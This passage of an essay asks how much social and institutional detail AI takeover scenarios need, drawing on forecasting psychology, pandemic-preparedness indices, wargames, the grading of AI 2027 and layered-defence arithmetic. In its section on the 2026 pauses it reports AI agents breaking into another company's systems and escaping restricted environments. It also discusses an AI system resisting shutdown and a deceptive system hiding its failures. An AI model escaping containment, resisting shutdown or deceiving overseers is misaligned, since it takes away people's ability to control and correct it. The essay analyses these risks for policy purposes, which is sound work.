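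A vivid story can also draw attention away from other routes to the same disaster, just as a bare list of two diagnoses drew attention away from appendicitis. A reader who knows only AI 2027 may picture takeover as a secret deal between an American and a Chinese system, followed by biological weapons. If she then learns that air filters would stop the weapons, she may think she has ruled out takeover in general. Detail can therefore lead readers to underestimate the likelihood of the disaster as well as overestimate it.

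Adding a probability to each item on the list may reverse the usual effect. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, told people that everybody had a 58% chance of catching a new infection from a flea bite. Some participants also saw a list of seven kinds of flea that could carry it. Others saw the same list with a probability for each kind, such as 8%, which together added up to 58%. Across 13 experiments, people thought an outcome less likely when they saw the separate probability of each cause, even though they also knew the total. Karmarkar and Kupor think people do something closer to averaging the small numbers than adding them.

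These were separate causes of one outcome, not successive steps in a story, so the result is more relevant to the convergence claim than to Marcus's calculation. If a writer believes that ten routes each have a 5% chance of ending in takeover, describing the routes might worry readers more than giving the numbers.

### Storylines in climate research

Climate researchers have argued about the same problem for years. Experts projecting energy use several decades ahead have been overconfident, and real events have often fallen outside the ranges they gave. Detailed storylines may make this worse, because reading one full account of how the world reaches a given level of emissions makes it harder to imagine other routes. The storylines may also be of little use to their intended readers. An influential set of emissions scenarios published in 2000 included long descriptions of future societies,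 but most climate modellers needed only a plausible series of emissions figures and ignored the rest.

Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues defend storylines for other purposes. They think storylines connect the physical side of climate change with the human side and help people explore the limits of what is plausible, which guards against surprise and false precision. For example, a storyline about three weeks of rain over a particular town can show its engineers that the pumps run on electricity from a substation that would be under water, even if nobody knows how likely that rain is.

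The two positions are easy to reconcile if they are about different judgements. Tversky and Kahneman also accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. The payments story could help a government discover that its power stations have no manual controls, but it would be a poor way to estimate whether the chance of losing the country was 1% or 30%.

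### Readers who don't believe the text

Readers fill in whatever a scenario leaves out about society, and sometimes they don't accept even the details it does include. So a writer who omits social detail because it can mislead may not get readers to concentrate on the AI.

The best evidence comes from trolley problems. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can save them by switching it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge version, you have to push a man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley. Readers are told that acting will save the five in both cases, so philosophers usually look for a moral difference to explain why people are so much less willing to push the man. But a reader might reasonably doubt that a man's body would stop a trolley.

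In seven studies with 968 participants, Ryazanov and colleagues (2018, *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination*) found that people didn't accept the stated outcomes of moral dilemmas, even when these were explicit. Participants substituted their own estimates of what would happen, and these estimates influenced their moral judgements. Some of what looks like a moral difference between two cases may therefore be a difference in what readers think would work. Shou and Song (2017, *Decisions in moral dilemmas*) also found that people gave different probabilities for the outcomes of two dilemmas resembling the switch and footbridge cases, and that these probabilities were associated with their choices.

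Even the wording can affect judgement. In experiments, people were less willing to kill the one person when told that an outcome "will" happen than when told that its probability was 100%.

These experiments tested judgements about whether an action is right, so they don't measure how far a similar substitution would change a forecast. But people who doubt an outcome that the text plainly states are unlikely to stay neutral about one that it leaves out. Readers also may not believe a stated detail, such as "the government didn't respond for six weeks".

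Nobody seems to have repeated the Istanbul experiment with a long AI scenario and a bare statement of its ending. It wouldn't be hard to do. Three groups could estimate the chance that humans permanently lose control to AI by 2035: one without reading anything, one after reading the race ending of AI 2027, and one after reading an equally long and well-written story in which the takeover fails. If the second group gave a higher figure than the first, that alone wouldn't show whether the story had informed them or merely swayed them. But if the third group's figure was lower than the first's by as much as the second's was higher, that would suggest a good story can shift estimates in either direction, whatever the evidence behind it. The researchers should probably ask everyone again a month later, when the readers have forgotten most of the details.

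## Whether institutional responses can be foreseen

A scenario's author can describe the regulators and the cabinet in as much detail as critics ask for and still be wrong about what they would do. If nobody can predict how institutions will respond, the author's incompetent energy ministry and the critic's competent one are both guesses. Public health offers a rare test of such predictions, because experts recorded which countries they thought were ready for a pandemic just before one began.

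### The best-prepared countries

In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic* describes the index's 140 questions, which cover laboratories, disease surveillance and the supply of epidemiologists, as well as political risks and whether a country has rehearsed its emergency plans. The United States ranked first and Britain second.

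*Should policy makers trust composite indices?* compares the preparedness rankings with case numbers from June 2020. The United States and Britain were among the worst-hit countries. Vietnam and New Zealand did better than the index suggested, and Jamaica and Fiji, which ranked among the least prepared, had virtually eliminated the virus.

*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* reports a correlation of 0.31 between countries' scores on the Global Health Security index and their Covid-19 deaths per million in the first half of 2020. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and this one should have been clearly negative, since better preparation is supposed to mean fewer deaths. Instead, countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths, though the scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation between countries (0.31 squared). The Joint External Evaluation,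 an older measure, did no better, at 0.37. The two measures agreed closely with each other (0.82), so the experts behind them had much the same idea of a well-prepared country, but the countries that fit it did not tend to have fewer deaths.

*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* found that the index did not predict how OECD members, most of them rich, responded. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, the index failed in most published attempts to check it against the pandemic.

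But most of these checks came early. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major countries of the European Union and Britain for longer. At first, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020 and reversed to −0.55 by July 2021, with better-prepared countries tending to have lost a smaller share of their population. His sample is small and excludes the United States. Still, anyone claiming that the index failed needs to specify the period they are judging it on.

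One explanation is that the index measured countries' resources, while outcomes in the first months depended on how leaders used them. The United States, for example, had excellent laboratories but banned private testing, for which Soares faults the government. Laboratories and hospitals may have mattered more later, after governments had made their worst mistakes. Part of the early result may also have nothing to do with governments, since the virus reached well-connected countries sooner and countries that test more record more deaths.

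The 2021 edition of the index still ranked the United States first, but it described every country as unprepared. *Monkeypox Outbreak in Peru*, a review that uses the index, gives the American score as 75.9 and the average as 38.9. If every country is unprepared, ranking first means only being less unprepared than the rest. This is a fair defence of the ranking, but it makes the index less useful to a scenario writer, who needs to know whether a country would cope.

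If AI emergencies are similar, facts about the starting society predict a government's first decisions poorly and the country's condition after 18 months somewhat better. In the payments story, the country has only "months".

### Governments played by other people

Instead of scoring a government's capacities, researchers can ask people to play the government and see what they do.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experiences of facilitators who oversaw 43 games of Intelligence Rising in four years. In the game, teams playing states and technology companies work through possible AI futures. Several patterns recurred: races to build better AI destabilised the world, avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation, and companies and their governments struggled to work toward the same goals.

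These are the facilitators' impressions, not a count of how often each thing happened. The rules also affect the result. If a game gives the leading team a large advantage, people who want to win will race, and their racing mostly reflects the rules rather than how real institutions would behave.

Each of RAND's games concentrates on a single crisis. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations, meant to prepare policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, describe a format in which a simulated National Security Advisor leads the discussion and the players work out what an emergency means for the United States. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, ran one such crisis four times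 with a simulated committee of the president's senior security advisers. Vermeer, whose team studied extinction scenarios, was a co-author.

Four runs aren't many. Suppose that half of all such committees would order a shutdown. Four out of four would then do so about 6% of the time:

$$0.5^4 \approx 0.06$$

So even a unanimous result wouldn't show that nearly every committee would choose a shutdown. Forty-three runs would be a much better sample, but the people in it would still be players rather than officials. Players who cut the power to a state don't have to answer to its governor, and nobody has spent years lobbying them. They also know the exercise is about dangerous AI, whereas a real official might spend the first week blaming an ordinary software fault or a foreign government. In RAND's format, the players learn at the start that there is a crisis, so the game largely leaves out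 the failure to notice one, which worries many scenario writers.

The games are better at showing what a government lacks than at predicting what it will do. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) contains a list of capabilities to build, based on one such exercise, including better biological surveillance and early warning, and "playbooks" for using them. If many players try to use a power that no official has, that gap is worth knowing about even if real officials would have tried something else. Rich Girven, who worked on the exercise, describes the field as still largely speculative and the games as practice, which seems about right.

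### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* gives up some accuracy to include dates that people can check. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through a scenario in detail is valuable even if the particular story is unlikely.

In February 2026, the team graded its own predictions. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the measurable ones at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Weighting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and the team didn't want those to dominate. That summer, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%.

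The table combines the two gradings, with technical and commercial predictions first and predictions about rivals, security and governments after them.

| AI 2027 | What the team found |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on a standard programming test by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| Leading companies are worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI got there in October |
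| China's best AI is about six months behind | Roughly right |
| The leading company is 3–9 months ahead of other American ones | The lead was 0–2 months |
| Its security can withstand criminal gangs and disloyal staff | Not yet, because AI agents can still get past it |
| By mid-2026, China has merged its AI projects and made computing power a priority | No sign of it |

Most of the technical predictions were months late, and the prediction about China hadn't come true at all. The team says its biggest error was in predicting how much attention the public would pay to AI. It blames this partly on the survey it chose, which showed no change even though AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier.

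An outside comparison from April 2026, *AI 2027 vs. Reality*, found a similar split. Safety problems had mostly arrived 12 to 18 months early, capabilities were roughly on schedule, and the public and political response was at least a year behind.

Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, a year-by-year account of AI up to 2026, is a partial exception. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises how much of it came true. He predicted that the US government would restrict chip exports to China, but he expected this in mid-2024 and it happened in late 2022. It seems easier to foresee that a government will act than to foresee when. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda, which did not happen.

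Professional forecasters did not do obviously better. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, studied the team's models in 2025 and expected progress to take longer, partly because it thought governments would intervene. Its forecasters found the scenario far-fetched at the time, but a year later they thought many of the scenario's specific predictions looked "scarily close" to reality.

The summer update also changed what the team forecasts. Earlier material had implied that the dates allowed for governments slowing AI development. The team now admits that it hadn't thought much about this and that some members had assumed the opposite. From now on, it will forecast dates on the assumption that AI develops as fast as is technically possible.

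This is more honest, but readers now have to estimate the political response themselves. One of the three forecasters gives a 60% chance that, if no government or company causes a delay, by January 2030 an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. If there is a 30% chance of a delay past that date, the overall chance is 42%. A headline that gave the 60% would present a conditional forecast as an unconditional one, as Nordmann described.

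### The pauses of 2026

The April comparison attributed the slow political response to the lack of any major public incident. One occurred in July, when, during an evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources towards safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the break-in, and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI planned to secure the research environments, monitor more of the models' written reasoning and do more alignment research.

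In September it happened again on a smaller scale, when a research model exploited a configuration error and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company then set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the software, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI patched the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* adds that frontier training now runs without internet access, and that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

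The federal government preferred to let the companies regulate themselves. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a four-point plan in September that relies on internal controls and independent audits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

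The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This suggests that the AI Futures Project's bad mark for public attention could have looked quite different four months later, although the poll doesn't correct that mark, because the question and the respondents were different. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Presumably some were worried about AI takeover and many about their electricity bills.

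Several bills before Congress would give the government powers that takeover scenarios assume nobody has. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain disasters. *Takeover Not Required* asked which institution would step in and on whose authority, and these bills give at least a formal answer.

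None of these proposals is law. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. The Democrat rewriting the FRONTIER Act may have to continue without the Republican who introduced it. States may move faster than Congress, because Democrats took full control of six more state governments and many candidates had promised to act on data centres and surveillance. The rewritten bill would override only weaker state AI laws.

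Tighter limits on chip exports to China may come sooner than any of this. They gained support in November partly because of a scandal involving the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. The executive resigned, the president lobbied the board, and the executive was back within two weeks, a sequence of events that an editor would have cut from a scenario.

### What each side can claim

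Critics who say that takeover scenarios leave out society can cite OpenAI's two pauses. In the race ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain continues because it fears a rival two months behind. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, OpenAI's American rivals were less than two months behind, yet OpenAI paused both times without a law requiring it. The second pause also led to repairs. This is close to what Garfinkel expected people to do after a warning shot.

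MIRI could say the same months fit the pattern it expects. The pause in September lasted 11 days, short enough for even a company with a narrow lead to take. The company that caused the problem decided how serious it was and when it was over. Most of the September repairs made it harder for a model to get out but did little to change what it would do if it got out. Carlsmith cautioned that people who see a warning may fix the wrong thing. The August plan includes alignment research, but a promise to do more research isn't evidence that the research has worked.

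Both readings fit because neither side said beforehand how long a pause would have to be, or who would have to order it, to count against their view. Suppose the optimists would have put the chance of a brief voluntary pause after such an incident at 60%, and the pessimists at 40%. Seeing such a pause would then multiply the odds that the optimists are right by only 1.5. A compulsory six-month halt would have been far more informative, as would no pause at all.

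The AI Futures Project deserves somewhat more credit than its record on politics suggests, because it made a prediction specific enough to check. It wrote that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, which turned out to be wrong. Leaving China out of the scenario would have avoided the error but would hardly have made the scenario better.

The record is also nearly all American, and most of it concerns one company reacting to incidents that ended without a catastrophe. It gives a little evidence about how institutions behave after a warning everybody can see. A deceptive system that hides its failures would test institutions differently.

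### Eighty hours of argument

If institutions are this hard to predict, two well-informed people can disagree about them for a long time. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on other questions. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on these and the median worried participant spent 31.

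At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.1% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The gap remained even though each group could summarise the other's arguments well and both put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at around 90%. The organisers identified four main disagreements, one of which was about how adequately society would respond to the danger.

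The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points.

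A little arithmetic shows why it would close so little. Suppose a sceptic at 0.12% thinks there is a 10% chance of such a finding, and that it would multiply her estimate by five. Her estimate has to be the average of where the two answers would leave her:

$$0.1 \times 0.6\% + 0.9 \times 0.067\% \approx 0.12\%$$

Even after the alarming answer, her estimate is 0.6%, and someone at 20% will still think she is complacent. A worried participant who starts at 20% and halves his estimate after a reassuring answer is still at 10%.

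The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics saw a 30% chance and the worried group a 40% chance of a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being. The sceptics expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in about 2450, and the worried group in about 2045. Four extra centuries would give institutions much more time to respond, so part of the disagreement about society may be about how soon that change will come.

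The institute's researchers later published the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025). The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and had said that real demonstrations would move them, and the incidents of 2026 are that kind of evidence. But a break-in during an evaluation doesn't quite meet the terms of the question about METR, and most of the study's questions don't resolve until 2030. Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk, which is itself a social response that someone would have to predict.

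## Standards for deciding how much detail a verdict needs

Trained forecasters can debate the danger from AI for 80 hours and still disagree about how society would respond, so a scenario writer can't wait for them to agree and needs a rule for which social facts to include. Climate researchers and government planners have worked on such rules for years because other people use their scenarios to plan sea walls and budgets.

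### A society without a climate policy

Climate researchers describe society and climate policy separately. Their Shared Socioeconomic Pathways are five accounts of how the world might develop this century, covering population, education, economic growth, technology and relations between countries. In one, countries cooperate and use less energy. In another, they distrust each other and grow slowly, and in a third, they get rich by burning fossil fuels. The basic version of each pathway contains no new climate policy. Researchers add that afterwards, so they can test the same emissions target in a cooperative world and a divided one. Modellers found ambitious targets much harder to reach in the divided world, and because the target was the same, they could attribute the difference to social conditions.

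The dispute over the climate pathway RCP8.5 shows how people can misread a scenario's figures when they forget the society assumed behind them. RCP8.5 belongs to an older set of four pathways that describe greenhouse gas concentrations in the air, and its name refers to 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre by 2100. Its developers assumed a population of about 12 billion, slow progress in energy technology, heavy coal use and no climate policy. These assumptions put it near the top of the range that researchers expected if the world did nothing about its emissions. Many later studies took only the gas concentrations and called the results "business as usual", which readers naturally took as a prediction.

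In 2020, the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that RCP8.5 required coal use to rise about fivefold by the end of the century, and that presenting it as the likely outcome was misleading. Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues argued the same year that total emissions since 2005 had been closer to RCP8.5 than to the other three pathways, and that RCP8.5 was still useful for planning up to 2050. These claims are compatible because a pathway that matches events well over 30 years can still match them badly over 80.

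The coal also matters more for estimating what will probably happen than for examining what could happen. An engineer testing whether a sea wall would survive extreme warming can use RCP8.5 without believing that anyone will burn the coal. An economist estimating the most likely damage can't, unless she has another reason to expect the same warming, such as carbon escaping from thawing soil.

### Leaving the government out on purpose

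The UK Government Office for Science made a similar separation in the AI scenarios it published in June 2026. It describes five versions of 2030 and scores each from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties: AI capability, access to the best models, security, adoption, job losses and global cooperation. Foreign governments act in these scenarios, for example by restricting trade in chips, but the British government introduces no new policy in any of them.

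In the Take-Off scenario, AI systems outperform experts at almost all cognitive tasks from 2029. They have hidden goals and significant control over critical systems. The scenario leaves out any response by British ministers because the officials who use it are supposed to add that themselves. They might add a rule that only people can operate the switches in power stations, then test the same rule in another scenario, Slow Burn, where legal limits and public distrust already keep AI systems from having much autonomy. The rule could make a big difference in Take-Off but add little except cost in Slow Burn.

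GO-Science deliberately had the government do nothing in Take-Off, so citing the scenario as a forecast for Britain would repeat the mistake made with RCP8.5. GO-Science gives no likelihoods, and because of how it chose its scenarios, readers can't work them out by counting how many scenarios include an event. For its first set, in 2023, it started with five uncertainties, each with two extremes, which gave 32 combinations. It checked every outcome against every other and dropped the incoherent combinations, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. If a danger appears in one of five scenarios chosen this way, that doesn't mean it has a 20% chance of happening.

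GO-Science acknowledges a drawback of the method. Public trust could be one of the most important influences on how far AI spreads, especially if distrust led the government to intervene, but the scenarios exclude government intervention. They can therefore include angry voters but not a new law passed in response.

### From 512 combinations to about ten stories

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has explained how it built the AI scenarios it finished in April 2025. Its staff began with 25 factors and kept nine, which they turned into yes-or-no questions. One was whether AI could make AI research at least three times faster. Another was whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, had made a binding agreement to restrict development of the most powerful models. The nine questions have 2<sup>9</sup>, or 512,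 possible sets of answers.

The staff narrowed down the combinations of answers by looking for pairs and triplets that didn't belong together. For example, they ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because they thought governments wouldn't make AI a national security priority without that automation. Ruling out one pair of answers removes a quarter of all the combinations, 128 in this case, so a short judgement about how governments think can greatly shrink the set.

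Some of the combinations the staff removed were plausible. They said they left out powerful, freely downloadable models without large-scale misuse because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because its absence was unlikely. They also excluded worlds with neither automated AI research nor a reliable way of aligning very capable systems, which describes the actual world in April 2025. Presumably they meant that alignment would matter less there. Taken literally, the four exclusions they list would leave 210 combinations. They grouped what remained into about ten stories and chose not to assign likelihoods to them.

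Publishing the definitions lets readers catch mistakes. The Centre defines a narrow American lead over China as less than one year, but describes the same factor as a lead of at least one year when explaining one of its exclusions. A reader would be much less likely to notice such an inconsistency in a story.

The 16 factors that the Centre dropped include most of the social ones. It classed some as "upstream", meaning that they matter mainly through their effects on other factors. These included public backlash, a global economic crisis, the 2024 American presidential election and a widespread belief that AI systems are conscious. A backlash, defined as more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress completely, would make an international agreement more likely. The Centre had already included that agreement as one of the nine factors it kept, so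 dropping the backlash avoided counting the same influence twice.

But a backlash can also work without a treaty, as it did when American voters passed more than 40 measures to restrict data centres in November 2026. None of the nine questions covers whether a country regulates AI within its own borders. This omission is more serious for someone who wants to bring about a treaty, since public opinion may be what she can influence.

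In the first draft of one ending, the arms race led to open conflict. Some outside experts suggested that governments might act more cautiously and remain rivals for years, so the Centre wrote both versions. Whether the scenario ended in war or a long standoff depended on an assumption about how cautiously governments would act.

Other researchers have faced even more combinations. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, describes a paper by Hua and Belfield on European competition law whose factors can combine in 486 ways. Hua and Belfield considered most of the factors separately rather than working through every combination. A study by Kilian and colleagues had 14 factors and 15,116,544 combinations, which a computer reduced to four scenarios using a survey of experts. Those four are useful as predictions only if the experts' forecasts are good.

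Considering factors separately is simpler but can give the wrong answer. Convergence Analysis gives the example of someone who would normally prefer human-level AI to arrive in 20 years rather than five. If AI systems turn out to be easy to align, the earlier date might be better. Similarly, in the famine models, new foods helped far more when countries kept trading.

### What the EU asks of AI companies

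The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) makes writing scenarios part of showing that an AI model is safe in the European Union. It applies to companies whose models could cause harm on a large scale, and those that sign it promise to develop "appropriate" scenarios for each systemic risk they identify. "Appropriate" covers both the number of scenarios and their level of detail, but the measure containing this commitment sets no figure for either. The measure also doesn't mention regulators, the public or anyone else who might respond.

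The code's general principles help a little. Under them, the detail in a company's documents should be proportionate to the risk, and the company should consider any software it can reasonably foresee others building its model into. The code is voluntary, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code's safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice.

Companies must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range or a probability distribution, but they must include a justification that states the assumptions and uncertainties behind it.

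A company could submit the payments story as it stands and call it appropriate. An official who disagreed would need a reason, and could cite the purpose of the scenarios, which is to help the company analyse the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. The code defines risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm, so a story that shows only that something could happen isn't enough for that decision.

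### A test for each verdict

How much detail a scenario needs therefore depends on its verdict, and an author can apply a different test to each kind.

A possibility verdict needs only one coherent way of filling in the story so that the events themselves lead to the ending. Whoever writes the payments story can choose any details that don't contradict one another.

For a probability verdict, she has to list the responses that would change the ending and give each a weight. An engineer might cut the power on the first day, the banks might go back to paper, or a neighbouring country might supply electricity while the government replaces the system. She also needs to state a period. Convergence Analysis notes that a 1% chance of catastrophe each year adds up to about 63% over a century:

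$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

She can still leave out the name of the energy minister, and everything else that would leave the ending as it is.

To support a policy verdict, the author needs to show which step the proposed measure changes and that the ending depends on that step. If she wants a law that requires manual controls, the story has to include a moment when somebody would use them. If she wants to stop governments from giving one system both the money and the electricity, she needs to describe the handover in detail but can say much less about what happens afterwards. Scenario scrutiny applies a similar test to a whole proposal, but this one also works on a single paragraph.

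### The layers in the payments story

Dividing the scenario into stages at which people could stop the disaster helps identify the step that a measure alters. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence. *Prevention* lowers the chance that a catastrophe happens, *response* the chance that it becomes global, and *resilience* the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction.

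The payments story is about control of one country, so the layers have to be adapted. Prevention covers everything that might keep the AI system from resisting its shutdown, including a decision not to give it so much power. Response covers what people do in the following days and weeks to stop it from taking control of the country. Resilience covers their ability to regain control after losing it.

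Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify failures of prevention by how many people cause the harm and what they know, so one sentence about who knew what can change which policy a story supports. If the government's advisers never imagined that the system might resist, the country faced an unseen risk, and research might have helped. If engineers had warned that this could happen by accident, the country needed enforced safety rules. If firms throughout the economy had each handed over their operations, knowing the danger but unwilling to fall behind their competitors, the main problem would have been coordination.

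Whether people can respond effectively depends mainly on how much damage the system can do by the time they are first able to react. They may have very little time if it can already deny the whole country money and electricity, but if it has to spread from one bank or ministry to the next, each step gives them another chance. The payments story begins with the system in charge of both networks, so its author needs to say what the system still lacks when the shutdown fails.

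Sienicki and Sienicki list several conditions for stopping a dangerous AI system. People have to be able to see what it is doing, find all its parts and isolate them. Somebody needs the authority to act, and the country needs a substitute that doesn't depend on the same system. They note that an organisation with the legal right to shut a system down and access to the machines can still hesitate because it has no other way to provide an essential service. In the payments story, a minister who can't pay pensions without the AI system might leave it running for another week.

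*No Place to Hide?* examines how different regions would cope with disasters such as nuclear war, pandemics and large cyberattacks. It found that the resilience factors that came up most often were geographic isolation, self-sufficiency, good government and decentralisation, and that these can conflict. Isolation might make a country safer from a pandemic, but the country in the payments story would be better off with neighbours who could send it electricity. Even Australia, which shows resilience to the widest range of disasters in the study, depends on continued trade and cooperation.

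### When safeguards fail together

The layers also make it possible to check the arithmetic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that prevention has a 0.5 chance of failing, response a 0.6 chance and resilience a 0.3 chance. If the layers are independent, the chance that the country loses control for good is

$$0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.09$$

Now suppose that when prevention fails, the other two layers each have a 0.9 chance of failing. Perhaps the AI system that resists its shutdown also runs the alarms in the control rooms and the phone network that the government would use to organise a recovery. The chance of permanent loss is then

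$$0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.405$$

This is four and a half times as high. The three original figures could all have come from honest tests if response and resilience were tested while the AI system was behaving normally. But the figures for those two layers can't be their overall failure rates. If a layer fails 90% of the time after an event that has a 50% chance of happening, it fails at least 45% of the time overall, which is more than 30%. Anyone who quotes a failure rate for a safeguard should therefore state the conditions under which it was measured.

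Halving the chance that prevention fails lowers the total risk from 9% to 4.5% if the layers are independent, and from 40.5% to about 20% if they fail together. *Defense in depth*, a short summary of the layers model, explains that when the risks multiply like this, halving any one of them halves the total, whatever its starting size. This is one reason Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spending substantial sums on all three layers.

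The rule is easy to misapply if the layers share a cause of failure. The table adds two other measures, a better response and an extra layer of defence, which are assumed to help only while the AI system is behaving normally.

| Measure | If the layers are independent | If they fail together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 40.5% |
| Prevention fails half as often | 4.5% | 20% |
| Response fails half as often in drills, but still fails 90% of the time after prevention has failed | 4.5% | 40.5% |
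| An extra layer fails 30% of the time in drills, but 90% of the time after prevention has failed | 2.7% | 36% |

If a government trained its operators on screens run by the AI system, their drill results might improve greatly without making the government any safer. It would do better to give the control rooms and the recovery team their own alarms and phones. If that made the layers independent, the risk would fall from 40.5% to 9%. To get the same result from prevention alone, the government would have to reduce the chance that prevention fails from 50% to about 11%.

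Sienicki and Sienicki make this point without numbers. Their October 2026 paper examines which barriers would have to fail for an AI system to cause a permanent catastrophe. They warn that checks may fail together if they share a model, data, infrastructure or a mistaken assumption, so the number of checks means little by itself. A backup may depend on the infrastructure it is supposed to replace.

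They also warn against judging a policy only by how well people recover. Suppose a country has an 8% chance of a mild crisis, from which it would recover nine times out of ten, and a 2% chance of a severe one, from which it would recover half the time. Its chance of permanent loss is 1.8%. A new law that prevents all the mild crises would lower that chance to 1%, even though the country's chance of recovering from a crisis would fall from 82% to 50%.

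Much of the argument over takeover scenarios is about whether safeguards would fail together. Buterin gives three preconditions for defending against the final attack in AI 2027, and each rules out a way all the defences could fail at once. Kokotajlo has doubts about the defenders' own AI systems, which adds another shared cause of failure. Soares sees the shared cause as a general lack of competence, while Kulveit and colleagues worry that people could lose their influence over every institution at the same time.

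Critics who expect society to cope usually think of its defences as independent. They can point to aviation, medicine and nuclear power, where regulators and engineers have learned to manage serious hazards. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that this record is a substantial reason for caution about predictions of disaster, but add that it shows only that institutions can improve, not that they will improve enough or in time. Another regulator or rival company seems very reassuring to someone who thinks the defences are independent, but much less so to someone who expects one superintelligent system to deceive them all.

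Neither side has to be certain. Let *s* be the probability that the layers share a cause of failure. With the same invented numbers, the total risk is

$$0.09(1 - s) + 0.405s = 0.09 + 0.315s$$

Someone who thinks *s* is 0.2 gets about 15%, and someone who thinks it is 0.8 gets about 34%, even if they agree about how well each safeguard works in a drill.

This disagreement is easier to investigate than what a future cabinet would do. An inspector can find out today which company supplies a country's banks and power stations, and whether the emergency phones work when the main network is down. She could also ask a control room to operate for a day with its AI system switched off. These tests would catch ordinary dependencies, which a government could remove before anything went wrong, but they wouldn't reveal what a much more capable system might find to exploit.

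### Invented weights and padded stories

Authors will often have to invent the weights that the test for probability verdicts requires, which is an obvious objection to the test. Convergence Analysis gives several reasons to distrust forecasts about AI: experts disagree widely, their answers depend on how researchers phrase the question, and by one analysis the forecasters in a 2019 tournament on AI progress only narrowly beat chance. GO-Science and the Centre for Future Generations may have been sensible to give no likelihoods.

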